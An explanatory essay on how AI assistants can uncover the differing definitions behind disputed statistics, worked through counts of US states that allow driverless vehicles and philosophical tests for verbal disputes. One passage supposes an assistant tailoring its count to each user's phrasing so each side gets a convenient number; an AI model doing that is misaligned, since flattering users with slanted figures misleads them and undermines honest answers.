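# How AI assistants can find and report the hidden definitions behind disputed statistics

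## How one number can carry several definitions

A statistic depends on definitions as well as facts. To count the US states that allow driverless cars, someone has to decide what a driverless car is, what a state must do to allow one, and on what date the count stops. People who quote the total mostly leave those decisions out. As a result, two people can give different totals without either being wrong, or give the same total and mean different things by it. AI assistants (chatbots, and search tools that use the same language models) get many questions like this. To answer them well, an assistant has to find the definition behind each number, which is much harder than finding the number.

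Suppose one person says that 26 states allow driverless cars and another says 35. Both totals come from real sources, but neither quite answers how many states allow driverless cars. The 26 comes from Farrah (2026), *Hit the Road, Mac*, written testimony to a US Senate committee by the head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group. The 35 comes from Vince Fong, a Republican congressman from California, as reported in Jenkins (2026), *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*. Farrah counted states with a statute on deployment, which means regular operation on public roads, not trials. Fong's total is for trucks and includes states that allow either testing or deployment. The two statements were also made six months apart, so some state laws may have changed in between.

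A difference in definitions is easier to miss when two sources give similar numbers, because nothing looks wrong. Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* reports that "about half the country" permits self-driving cars. Madden (2026), in *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards*, reports that roughly half of the states have their own rules for driverless cars. New York has rules, but according to Axios they still require a human operator behind the wheel, so the state counts toward Madden's figure but not Axios'.

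### The vocabulary

A *counting rule* determines what goes into a figure by specifying the thing counted, the population, the threshold, the period and the treatment of unclear cases. In Farrah's figure, the thing counted is a state with a deployment statute, the population is all US states, and the date is February 2026. For the threshold, Farrah uses "autonomous vehicle" only for Levels 4 and 5 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions while a person stays ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over within set limits, such as one city, and a Level 5 car would need nobody to take over anywhere. The testimony includes no rule for unclear cases such as Louisiana, where the deployment law covers only commercial vehicles.

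A *reading* is one of the distinct meanings a question or claim can have, each with its own counting rule. "How many states allow driverless cars?" might mean how many have passed a law authorising them, how many let a car run with nobody inside, how many let a company test one with an employee at the wheel, or how many do not forbid them. Axios points out that some states have no law on driverless cars, which leaves their status open to argument.

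An *item list* is the set of named cases behind a total. Farrah's footnote names only fifteen of the 26 states, the ones with senators on the committee, and Jenkins gives no list for Fong's 35. The totals show only that the two counts differ by nine. Without both full lists, readers can't tell whether Fong counted all of Farrah's states plus nine more or, for example, left out three of them and included twelve others.

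*Definitional slippage* is a change in what a word covers while the word stays the same. It can happen between two speakers, between a figure's source and its use, or between two steps of one argument.

"Driverless" is unusually prone to this, partly because legal definitions differ between states. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the District of Columbia's transport department, notes that some states class Levels 3 to 5 as fully automated, while others include only Levels 4 and 5. Everyday usage is looser still. Jenkins quotes a Texas official of the Teamsters, the union that represents truck drivers, defending a bill to require "a human operator in a driverless truck". The phrase makes sense if "driverless" describes the truck's equipment rather than whether anyone is in the driver's seat.

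### Three forms of slippage

When two parties apply different rules to the same word, as the people with 26 and 35 do, each is likely to conclude that the other is badly informed. Rechecking their own sources won't help, because each will find the same number again and become surer of it. An assistant has to compare the two sources to see that they use different rules.

Slippage can also occur with only one speaker, when someone takes a figure from a source and reports it as a count of something else. Smith (2026), in *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, a paper from the Connecticut legislature's research office, counts 38 states whose laws address liability coverage for operating or testing autonomous vehicles. A blogger might turn this into "38 states allow driverless cars". The number would be correct and the source sound, but the 38 include Massachusetts, which allows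 only testing, and only with a licensed driver in the vehicle. An assistant can catch the change only by checking Smith's paper, because the blogger's sentence contains no sign of it.

The remaining form, which logicians call equivocation, occurs within a single argument. Someone might argue that 35 states already allow autonomous trucks, so in most of the country a truck may already haul freight with nobody in the cab, so a federal law permitting this would change little. The premise uses Fong's rule, which counts a state if it allows testing, but the conclusion requires a stricter rule that counts only states allowing commercial runs with an empty cab. For example, Jenkins reports that in August 2026 the trucking company Kodiak received a California permit to test its trucks with a safety driver on board. Such a permit is enough to count California under Fong's rule, but it doesn't show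 that trucks may haul freight there with nobody in the cab. The assistant may not need to look anything up to find this switch, since asking what "allow" means at each step reveals it.

### Errors, samples, borderline cases and lies

Some doubtful numbers are plain errors rather than slippage, meaning they are wrong by their own rule, and an assistant that treats every discrepancy as a matter of definition will explain these mistakes away. IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a state-by-state table from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, has "none" in the row for Connecticut. Smith, who works for Connecticut's legislature, cites a Connecticut statute on testing. Both documents cover testing, so a difference of rule does not obviously explain the conflict. More likely, one entry is mistaken or out of date. A careful recount under the stated rule will remove a discrepancy caused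 by an error, but not one caused by two different rules.

Sampling uncertainty arises when researchers survey some people to learn about a whole population. Jenkins cites a March 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, in which 85% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with autonomous trucks. Another sample would have given a slightly different percentage. A larger sample would narrow the likely range, but no sample size would settle what "concerned" covers. A count of states has no sampling error, because there are only fifty and anyone can check them all, but it still depends just as much on how the thing being counted is defined.

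A category is vague when people who share a definition of it are unsure whether a borderline case fits. For example, IIHS lists Virginia under deployment on the basis of a single pilot programme of self-driving trucks that carry crash cushions behind road crews. Two people could agree on what "a state with deployment" means and still both hesitate over Virginia, because their definition doesn't settle the case and they need to add to it. With slippage, nobody hesitates, because each person has a clear rule, but the rules differ. Vagueness leads to slippage when one person counts Virginia and another leaves it out, and neither says so.

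A lobbyist can pick the rule that gives the most convenient total and keep quiet about it, but honest people can also use different rules. Farrah and Fong were both arguing for federal legislation on autonomous vehicles, so opposing interests don't obviously explain the gap between 26 and 35. Before accusing anyone of misleading the public, an assistant that finds two rules also needs evidence of intent, such as a sign that the speaker knew of the difference and hid it.

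### Why the problem is acute for AI assistants

People mixed up definitions long before there were chatbots, but an AI assistant also condenses several pages into a sentence. The Axios article cites research from UC San Diego in which 85% of people said that driverless cars would mean unemployment for ride-hailing and delivery drivers. An assistant could combine this with the 85% from the truck poll and write, "Surveys find that 85% of people worry about driverless vehicles." That sounds as though the surveys had the same finding, but the first was about cars and jobs, and the second was about sharing the road with trucks. Someone who had opened both pages might have noticed the difference, but a user who sees only the summary can't.

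An assistant may also never see the definition. Search tools usually give a language model a few passages rather than whole documents, and writers tend to define a term once without repeating the definition. In Farrah's testimony, the definition of an autonomous vehicle is on page 2 and the total of 26 is on page 16. A tool that fetched only the paragraph with the total would miss the definition and get only a hint of it, which is that many of the statutes authorise Level 4 or 5 vehicles.

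Commercial contracts give special meanings to ordinary words. When Wu and Xiao (2026) retrieved passages to answer questions about such contracts in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, the definition needed for the answer was present in only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets. One contract defined "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached exhibit, and another clause required the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not in the exhibit, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered correctly only when it had the definition.

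They also wrote questions based on invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, so that they could control which words had unusual meanings. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra gave wrong answers to 36.5% of the questions about common words with a new meaning, 12.7% of those about made-up words, and 4.2% of those about words in their usual sense. The model made more errors on redefined common words than on made-up ones, which fits the idea that it falls back on the meaning it already knows. The same could happen with "allow" and "driverless", which are both very familiar words.

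The models' own behaviour also gave little warning. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 229 of 761 questions wrongly at first, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further tries. On the redefined common words, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. A second opinion from another model helps less than one would hope, since DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra missed, compared with about 29% if their errors had been unrelated. Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the original definition from the source raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%, while a definition it had written from its own general knowledge raised it to only 71%.

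Models drafted the answer keys behind these figures, and when two other models checked twenty of the contract questions, both agreed with the key on only thirteen. Supplying the definition fixed only about half of the errors on the contracts, and none of the questions concerned statistics. The percentages probably don't carry over to questions about state laws. But models very likely make the same kind of mistake there, confidently answering in the ordinary sense of a familiar word that the document defines elsewhere.

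People on opposite sides of a dispute may also ask for the same number. Teamsters California sued the state's motor vehicle department in August 2026 over its new rules for autonomous vehicles, and Farrah publicly urged that the suit be thrown out. A union organiser and an industry lobbyist could ask the same assistant the same question. A total that includes test permits makes the technology look more widely accepted than a total restricted to empty cabs. If the assistant picks one counting rule without saying so, it favours one side, even if nobody intended that. Worse, it may follow each user's phrasing and give each of them a number that suits their side.

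### The order of the work

Several fields have studied parts of this problem. Argumentation researchers have ways to tell whether two people disagree about the facts or only about what a word means. Survey methodologists have long dealt with the gap between what a researcher wants to know and what a question measures, which they call specification error. Model evaluation, the field of Wu and Xiao's experiments, provides methods for measuring how often assistants go wrong and whether a remedy works.

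An assistant has to work in order, because each step uses what the previous one found. Suppose a user asks how many states allow driverless cars. The assistant first has to notice that "allow" and "driverless" both have more than one meaning. It then traces each total it has found to a counting rule, and to a list of the states counted if there is one. After that, it can sensibly decide whether to ask what the user means or to answer, perhaps for two readings at once. A student writing an overview may want several readings, but a haulier planning a route needs a particular one.

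Sometimes people disagree about the definition itself, such as whether a truck with a safety operator on board should count as driverless. The assistant then has to weigh the competing definitions without presenting a choice between them as a fact. It also has to say how sure it is of the answer under each definition, since it may have good evidence on deployment statutes and very little on states whose laws don't mention the subject. It is difficult to do this in an answer short enough that the user still reads the part about definitions. Developers and outside evaluators need to test whether the assistant catches hidden differences of definition and whether it avoids adding warnings to questions without such differences.

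## Counting the US states that allow driverless vehicles

The July 2026 table from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports at least three counts of the states that allow driverless vehicles. Thirty-six states have some provision on testing or deploying them. Of those, 28 allow deployment in some form. Only 21 let companies deploy Level 4 and 5 vehicles generally, with no human aboard from the start. The table lists each state separately without giving totals, so anyone counting from it has to decide first what qualifies as allowing driverless vehicles.

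### Levels, testing and drivers

Farrah's definition of an autonomous vehicle starts at Level 4 of the SAE scale, but the IIHS table also covers Level 3. At Levels 0 to 2, the person in the driver's seat is driving and has to watch the road, even if the car is steering and braking. A Level 3 car still needs a steering wheel and pedals because it can hand control back to a person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). A Level 4 vehicle does not need them. Robotaxis are Level 4, and nobody sells a Level 5 vehicle.

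The level describes the equipment, not who is on board, so a taxi with an employee at the wheel can still be Level 4. Hawaii accepts Level 4 and 5 vehicles for testing but requires a licensed driver in every one. Product names don't reliably show whether a vehicle is driverless either. Route Fifty's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025) describes Tesla's Full Self-Driving as needing "minimal intervention from the driver", so it still needs a driver.

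Pilot programmes and demonstration projects fall somewhere between testing and deployment, so anyone counting states has to classify them as one or the other. Some states let companies test empty vehicles, and others allow deployment only after a period with a driver aboard, so the presence of a safety driver doesn't reliably distinguish testing from deployment.

Rules about drivers also come in two kinds: those that require the operator to hold a licence and those that require the operator to be in the vehicle. IIHS's *Autonomous vehicle laws* (2024), an earlier edition of the same table, had a column for each. Pennsylvania's entries were "yes" for the licence and "no" for presence, which would allow a licensed person to supervise from an office. In the 2026 edition, IIHS merged the two columns into one on exceptions from the licensed driver requirement, which makes the distinction harder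 to see.

### Three totals from one table

The July 2026 table puts every state into one of five groups. The first two groups contain the 28 states with some form of deployment, and the first four contain the 36 with any provision.

| Position in July 2026 | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| General deployment, no human aboard required from the start | 21 | Alabama, Arizona, California, Florida, Georgia, Iowa, Kentucky, Mississippi, Nebraska, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, West Virginia |
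| Deployment with a restriction, or with no entry on drivers | 7 | Arkansas, Colorado, Kansas, Louisiana, Michigan, Montana, Virginia |
| Testing only, no licensed driver aboard required | 3 | Maine, Ohio, Washington |
| Testing only, licensed driver aboard required | 5 | Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York, Vermont |
| No provision | 14 | Alaska, Connecticut, Delaware, Idaho, Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Missouri, New Jersey, Oregon, Rhode Island, South Carolina, Wisconsin, Wyoming |

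The District of Columbia also has a testing provision. It isn't a state, but a count of "jurisdictions" would include it and come to 37 instead of the 36 in this table.

The total of 21 depends on a small inference. For thirteen of those states, IIHS says only that the vehicles do not require a "licensed driver", not whether anyone has to be inside. Read literally, that could include a state that requires an adult in the car, licensed or not. The 2024 edition makes this unlikely. Its column on whether an operator must be in the vehicle lists "no" for eleven of the 21 states and "depends on level of vehicle automation" for the other ten. The latter fits a rule that only Level 3 cars need someone aboard.

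The seven states included in the count of 28 but not in the count of 21 are excluded for different reasons, and some users may want to include some of them. Arkansas requires a licensed driver in the vehicle for the first six months of a company's programme. Kansas has a similar rule for the first twelve months, but exempts vehicles that aren't meant to carry people and vehicles without manual controls. A delivery robot could run in Kansas with nobody on board from its first day, but a taxi with a steering wheel could not. Someone who doesn't care about start-up periods can include both states, for a total of 23.

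Colorado and Montana drop out of the count because IIHS lists them as "not addressed" in the column on drivers. That entry marks a gap in the information, not a requirement to have a driver. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, now offers driverless rides in Denver. Smith adds that Level 4 and 5 vehicles in Montana will have to follow rules that a state department has yet to write.

The remaining three states allow only certain kinds of vehicle. Louisiana's law lets commercial motor vehicles run without an operator aboard, so the state counts for a trucking company but not for a family hoping to buy a driverless car. Michigan lets companies test any automated vehicle but restricts deployment to "on-demand networks", meaning fleets that people summon for a ride. IIHS says only that a vehicle in Michigan "appears not to require" a licensed driver inside. Virginia's entry covers only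 the crash-cushion trucks, which need a licensed driver when they are outside an active work zone.

Maine, Ohio and Washington do not allow deployment, but they let companies test without a licensed driver in the vehicle. A count of states where a vehicle with nobody in it might legally be on the road, for any purpose, would add these three and the five states from the second row that let at least some vehicles run empty at some stage, for a total of 29. Adding Colorado and Montana, whose entries leave the matter open, would make it 31. Someone worried about meeting an empty car on the motorway may well want this count, although hardly anyone would guess that from the words "allow driverless cars".

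IIHS attaches footnotes to eight states, including four of the 21: California, Kentucky, New Mexico and Pennsylvania. Such footnotes usually mark exceptions, and other sources show the kinds of conditions that apply. Smith lists California as allowing operation after approval, and Pennsylvania's insurance rule as applying to "approved" vehicles. Stateline's *Self-driving cars aren’t here yet, but states are getting the rules ready* (2024) reports that Kentucky's law extends to the largest commercial trucks only after July 2026. A count of states open to heavy driverless trucks might therefore have excluded Kentucky in June and included it in August, without the legislature voting again. New Mexico was still a testing state in IIHS's 2024 edition.

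A state with no footnote can also have a permit system. In an October 2025 presentation to Virginia legislators, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association said Texas had just created an authorisation process for driverless vehicles that carry goods or passengers for hire. "No human aboard from the start" therefore means from the start of authorised operation, and a company still needs approval before it can begin.

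State law has continued to change since July. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a bill that gives autonomous vehicle companies new duties in emergencies, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's post *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The bill adds conditions but leaves California among the 21. In Washington, DC, a council committee held a hearing in July on a bill to permit commercial service, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. Passing that bill would not change the number of states, because DC is not a state. The totals should still be given with their July date, since one new statute elsewhere would change them.

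### Where people can already ride

A user who asks how many states "have" driverless cars may want to know where they could ride in one. By that definition, the count is at least seven. In August 2025, Route Fifty reported Waymo service in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, which covers Georgia, Texas, California and Arizona. In September 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) added Denver and Tampa, bringing in Colorado and Florida. The following month, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) listed Nashville, Tennessee, among the places where Waymo was expanding its driverless service.

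Nevada may be an eighth state. The Congressional Research Service lists Las Vegas among the cities with Level 4 taxis or ride-hailing, and cites the launch there of Zoox, another robotaxi company. A launch doesn't show that passengers pay, so Nevada counts as a state with driverless rides, but not yet as one with paid driverless rides.

Compton reports that Waymo operates in 14 cities. That number sounds much more impressive than seven states, but it describes the same business, and a writer could easily use it by mistake in a sentence about states. The list of seven states also can't be used to check the list of 21. Colorado is only on the list of seven, and most of the 21 have no known service because companies don't have to operate everywhere they're permitted to.

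### Other published counts

Totals from other compilers run from 23 to 43. The highest comes from the Congressional Research Service, which reports that 43 states had enacted "automated-vehicle-related legislation" by February 2026, citing a database kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Such laws don't necessarily allow automated vehicles. New Jersey, for instance, has created a working group to study the subject, but the IIHS table lists no provision there on testing or deployment.

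Smith's list of 38 states with liability rules is only two longer than IIHS's list of 36, but the lists disagree on six states. Smith leaves out Montana and Virginia, which have no insurance rule for these vehicles, and includes Connecticut, Illinois, Minnesota and Oregon, which IIHS lists under "none". The disagreements come partly from the question each compiler asked and partly from how each classified the state.

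Smith's paper also implies a second total. Of the 38 states, 25 allow operation as well as testing, and Montana allows operation without an insurance rule, which makes 26. Farrah's February 2026 testimony gives the same number. *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, also gives 26 states with "full deployment" in the caption to a map dated April 2026.

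The three matching totals may not cover the same states, so they don't necessarily confirm each other. Smith's 26 include New Hampshire and exclude Michigan. A 2025 submission to the Maryland legislature in support of a bill there, *SB 949*, lists 25 states with "substantially similar" laws, including Michigan, and puts New Hampshire among the testing states. If Farrah's association classifies the two states that way, its 26 and Smith's each include at least one state that the other omits. MultiState's caption gives the rule and the total but doesn't name the states, so it can't be used to check whether the totals cover the same ones.

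Two of the appearances of 26 come from the same count. The study for the District of Columbia by Buckley and colleagues takes its map of deployment statutes as of October 2025 from the industry presentation that had a slide headed "26 States Have AV Deployment Statutes". An assistant that found the map in a government report and the total in a trade group's testimony might report that two sources agree, when both come from the association.

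A total can also stay the same while the states in it change. The IIHS table had provisions for 36 states and the District of Columbia in both July 2024 and July 2026, but in between, Connecticut and Illinois left the list and Maryland and Montana joined it. A researcher who compared only the totals would miss these changes. The number of deployment states did rise, from 25 to 28, with the addition of Montana, New Mexico and Virginia. But Virginia was added only for trucks that follow road crews, so the increase overstates how far driverless cars have spread.

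Buckley and colleagues reprint a table from around June 2023 in which 23 states allow deployment, three of them for commercial purposes only. IIHS's list of 25 a year later adds Kentucky and South Dakota. The 2023 table uses postal abbreviations, and between Arizona and California it has "AK" (Alaska), where the compilers evidently meant Arkansas. The entry is for commercial deployment, and IIHS's 2024 table has Arkansas with that restriction and no row for Alaska. An assistant that expanded the abbreviations automatically would still count 23 states, but would list Alaska instead of Arkansas.

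In the RealClearPolicy opinion piece *25 States Have Autonomous Vehicle Laws*, Farrah also gave an industry count for 2024, calling Kentucky "the twenty-fifth state" with a deployment statute. The headline describes a broader category than the article counts. By July 2024, IIHS listed 36 states with some provision on autonomous vehicles, but readers who saw only the headline would think that half the states had no laws on the subject.

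| Total | Source and date | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Buckley and colleagues, data from about June 2023 | Deployment, including commercial only |
| 25 | RealClearPolicy, 2024 | A deployment statute |
| 25 | IIHS, July 2024 | Deployment, including Michigan's partial permission |
| 25 | *SB 949*, 2025 | Laws "substantially similar" to a Maryland bill |
| 26 | Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, October 2025 | A deployment statute |
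| 26 | MultiState, April 2026 | "Full deployment" |
| 28 | IIHS, July 2026 | Deployment of any kind |
| 36 | IIHS, July 2026 | Any provision on testing or deployment |
| 38 | Smith, July 2026 | Liability rules for testing or operation |
| 43 | Congressional Research Service, February 2026 | Any related legislation |

Jenkins reports that Representative Fong gave a figure of 35 states for driverless trucks. This is closest to IIHS's count of 36, and both figures cover testing as well as deployment.

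### Where compilers disagree about the same state

IIHS's own 2024 edition, like Smith's paper, listed Connecticut as a testing state with a $5 million liability requirement. Unless someone can show that the law has since lapsed, Smith's entry deserves more trust than the "none" in IIHS's 2026 edition.

For Illinois, Smith cites a 2018 executive order under which companies register to test. A rule against counting executive orders can't explain why IIHS excludes Illinois, because IIHS includes Ohio, whose testing provision is, by Smith's account, also a 2018 executive order. IIHS may have had some other reason, such as a change in the Illinois order's status.

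Minnesota is harder to classify. Smith's entry is for "testing and demonstration projects" through the state's transport department, again under an executive order. A compiler who wants to know what private companies may do could reasonably leave out projects that a state agency runs. Oregon has only a voluntary form on which companies can tell the state about their tests and insurance. Smith includes Oregon because of that form, while IIHS lists "none". Either choice is reasonable if the compiler applies it consistently.

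Three sources classify Michigan differently. Smith lists it under testing, IIHS under testing plus deployment for on-demand fleets, and the Maryland submission among the states with full authorisation. Smith was looking for insurance rules and cites the section on what a manufacturer must prove before a test. That entry is not evidence that Michigan bans robotaxis, because Smith was not examining whether they could operate.

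Sources appear to contradict each other on Virginia. IIHS listed the state under "deployment" in July 2026, but in November, All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026) reported the Virginia Association of Counties' view that the state has "no specific law" or regulation on testing, permitting or deployment. Most of the contradiction arises because IIHS's entry is about a pilot with crash-cushion trucks, while the association was writing about robotaxis, delivery vehicles and the like. The association's wording is too broad if the pilot has a legal basis, but IIHS's one-word label is more misleading for anyone hoping to take a driverless taxi in Richmond. A legislative group voted in August to recommend a supervised pilot for commercial services, and the General Assembly next meets in January. The Waymo vehicles now mapping roads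 in northern Virginia have human drivers.

### States without a law

Smith describes some arrangement in seven of the fourteen states that IIHS lists under "none". Smith finds testing arrangements in Connecticut, Illinois, Minnesota and Oregon, and reports that Wyoming allows testing administratively and asks companies to report it voluntarily. South Carolina allows private testing on a closed track. Wisconsin lets owners register autonomous vehicles, but its transport department's guidance is that drivers must be in physical control at all times. Smith mentions no arrangement for the other seven states: Alaska, Delaware, Idaho, Indiana, Missouri, New Jersey and Rhode Island.

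Whether a state with no law on driverless cars "allows" them depends on whether the law permits or forbids what it doesn't mention. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, made the best-known case that it permits them in *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (2014). Walker Smith starts from the principle that whatever the law does not prohibit is permitted, then looks for a prohibition in a 1949 international road treaty, federal vehicle standards and state vehicle codes. The treaty requires every vehicle to have a driver who can control it, which Walker Smith thinks a human who can intervene would probably satisfy. Federal standards govern how manufacturers build vehicles and don't generally ban automation. State codes are written for human drivers, and some of their rules may complicate automated driving, but Walker Smith concludes that they probably don't forbid it.

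Walker Smith also mentions an op-ed that called driverless cars illegal in all 50 states. That claim makes sense only under the opposite presumption, that a car without a human driver is unlawful until a legislature authorises it. Two people who agree on what the vehicle codes say could therefore count zero states or nearly fifty, depending on which presumption they start from.

Under Walker Smith's presumption, the total from the July 2026 table would be 42, combining the 28 states with deployment and the 14 without a provision. The eight testing-only states would not count, because their rules are restrictions. If Wisconsin's guidance is binding, the total is 41. Adding only the seven states with no arrangement at all to the 28 would give 35. Fong's number for trucks is also 35, but it is derived in a completely different way.

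There are good reasons not to base a count on the presumption. Walker Smith's reading of the treaty depends on a human who can intervene, so it is weaker for an empty taxi than for a car with someone in the front seat. In Wisconsin, an agency found a driver requirement even though the legislature has passed no statute on the subject. Cities may also step in. *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*, from Axios, reports that Minneapolis and Portland are trying to write local ordinances for robotaxis that companies are already testing there. Those tests partly support Walker Smith, since companies evidently feel free to start in states where IIHS finds no provision, but testing is far from running a commercial fleet of empty cars.

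The word "allow" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that someone gave permission or merely that nobody objected. The Virginia Association of Counties distinguishes the two when it writes that autonomous vehicles are "not expressly prohibited" but that the state has no framework for them. A count that made the same distinction would put states whose laws don't address driverless vehicles in a separate category from yes and no, as the IIHS table does.

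### What industry and the Teamsters want from the count

Farrah's association publishes counts of deployment statutes, and in the 2024 article Farrah used the count of 25 states to argue that autonomous vehicles have support in both Republican and Democratic states. Farrah added that these states are home to 193 million people and that their laws are similar enough to avoid a patchwork. The argument is useful in states that haven't legislated because it makes them look late. The association also asks for a federal framework for the whole country, which was the subject of Farrah's testimony in February 2026.

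A count of statutes works well for these purposes because it gives a state with conditions the same weight as one without. Arkansas, which requires six months with drivers, counts the same as Arizona. That doesn't make the industry's number wrong. The association says it counts deployment statutes, and it could have reached a larger total by including states that allow only testing. But the count is poor evidence that a company could run driverless vehicles in 26 states on the same terms.

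In May 2025, the Teamsters (2025) urged Texas lawmakers to pass a bill requiring trained human operators in autonomous vehicles, just as the trucking company Aurora was taking safety drivers out of its trucks. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who promised to block any bill without such a requirement and without a right for local communities to set their own rules.

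News coverage of this campaign counts bills. Bloomberg Government reports that labour groups blocked proposals in at least eight states in 2026. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* names six states where the union helped to defeat bills that would have allowed driverless vehicles: Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington. Neither number is the union's answer to Farrah's 26, and an assistant that presented them as rival counts would invent a disagreement. A state can defeat a bill and still have existing rules that allow some driverless vehicles. Washington, for example, is one of the six but lets companies test without anyone in the vehicle.

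The union's demand matters to the choice between 28 and 21 because a state that allowed deployment but required an operator in every vehicle would count toward the 28 but not the 21. Its law might well be a deployment statute under the industry's rule. If Texas had adopted the union's terms for all autonomous vehicles, the count of 21 would have fallen to 20 and the count of 28 would not have changed. In the July 2026 table, Texas still requires no licensed driver for Level 4 and 5 vehicles.

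## Telling a dispute about words from a dispute about facts

Someone who says that 28 states allow driverless vehicles and someone who says 36 may both have read the same IIHS table correctly. If they agree about what each state's law permits and differ only over whether testing counts as "allowing", they are having a *verbal dispute*, a disagreement that would disappear if they agreed on what the word means. Looking up more state laws won't help them. But if they disagree about whether Connecticut still has a statute on testing, they should look up the law. An assistant that finds two conflicting figures needs a way to tell which kind of dispute it is dealing with.

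### Taking the word away

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some term in the sentence means. A rough check is to ask whether reasonable people in their position would agree about the sentence once they agreed on the term's meaning. If they would, the dispute is verbal with respect to that term. The check can fail in odd cases. For example, settling a point about language might put two people in such a cooperative mood that they also stop arguing about the facts.

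William James described a famous example in 1907. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? If "go round" means passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, south and west of it, he does. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it, he doesn't, because the squirrel turns as he walks. Once people make this distinction, James said, there is "no occasion for any farther dispute".

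People can also have a factual dispute over the same sentence. If one person thought the animal was a mouse, defining "go round" wouldn't settle a disagreement over "the man goes round the squirrel". An assistant therefore can't rely on a list of questions that lead to verbal disputes. Whether "how many states allow driverless cars?" leads to a verbal dispute depends on what the people arguing about it already agree on.

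It would be simplest to ask both people what they mean, but many of us use words perfectly well without being able to define them. Chalmers offers a *method of elimination* that doesn't rely on definitions:

1. Bar the disputed term, along with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and that forms part of the original dispute.
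3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly factual. If there is none, it is wholly verbal, apart from a rare exception for very basic words.

A new sentence is part of the original dispute if agreeing that it is true would lead both people to accept the original sentence, and agreeing that it is false would lead both to reject it, but not merely because they learned how to use the word. Suppose two people are arguing over whether Pluto is a planet. Both treat the president of an astronomical society as the authority on the term, but they disagree about what the president said in a speech. A recording of the speech would end their argument, but only because they would learn what to call a planet, so the sentence about what the president said is not part of the original dispute.

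If the two people arguing about the squirrel can't use "go round" or "circle", they have nothing left to disagree about. Both accept that the man passed to the north, east, south and west of the animal and never saw its back, so the dispute is wholly verbal. If one of them believed that the squirrel had stopped moving halfway, they would disagree about a fact, namely whether the man walked past the squirrel's back.

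A dispute about a statistic usually takes longer. Suppose one person has Smith's list of 38 states and another has IIHS's list of 36, and they argue about how many states "have rules for" autonomous vehicles. Each total is the sum of fifty yes-or-no decisions, so it makes sense to apply the method to each of the six states on which the lists disagree.

If neither reader can use the phrase "have rules for", Smith's reader has to talk about liability insurance for testing or operating the vehicles, and IIHS's reader about provisions on testing or deployment. Both can then agree that Montana and Virginia have a provision but no insurance rule, which settles the dispute over those states. The same goes for Oregon's voluntary form and Minnesota's state-run projects. But going by their lists, the readers still disagree about whether Connecticut has a testing statute in force. Smith's reader thinks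 it does, and IIHS's reader thinks it doesn't. Both should count Connecticut if the statute is in force and leave it out if it has lapsed. Nobody can tell whether the disagreement over Illinois is about words or facts without knowing why IIHS left the state out.

The argument over 36 and 38 is therefore a *partly verbal dispute*, one in which some disagreement remains after the parties agree on what the word means. An assistant that attributed the whole gap to different definitions would be wrong about Connecticut, since the definitions explain only the disagreement over Montana.

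When both sides have already defined the disputed word, Chalmers suggests the shortcut of replacing it with a numbered term for each definition. For example, "allow-1" could mean permitting deployment, and "allow-2" could mean permitting testing or deployment. Both readers of the IIHS table can then accept that 28 states allow-1 driverless vehicles and 36 states allow-2 them.

Elimination also works on a claim that nobody has disputed. An assistant can try to restate the headline "Half of states allow driverless cars" without "allow" or "driverless". If the article doesn't contain enough information to do so, the assistant doesn't yet know what the headline means.

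### Agreement that hides a disagreement

People who agree may still mean different things, and they have no dispute to warn them that something needs checking. In *Misinterpretation and pseudoagreement*, the philosopher Arne Naess (2005) starts from an exchange in which one person makes a claim and another nods or says "certainly". If the listener has accepted a different claim from the one the speaker had in mind, they are in pseudo-agreement.

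A misunderstanding about words can be fatal. Walton (2000), in *New Dialectical Rules For Ambiguity*, describes the 1977 collision of two passenger jets on a foggy runway in Tenerife, which killed 583 people. A pilot radioed "We are now at takeoff", meaning that the plane was lifting off, but the controller took it to mean that the plane was waiting on the runway.

The three published counts of 26 states may be a harmless case of the same thing. Farrah, Smith and MultiState could all agree that "26 states allow deployment", but they might disagree if asked about Michigan or New Hampshire.

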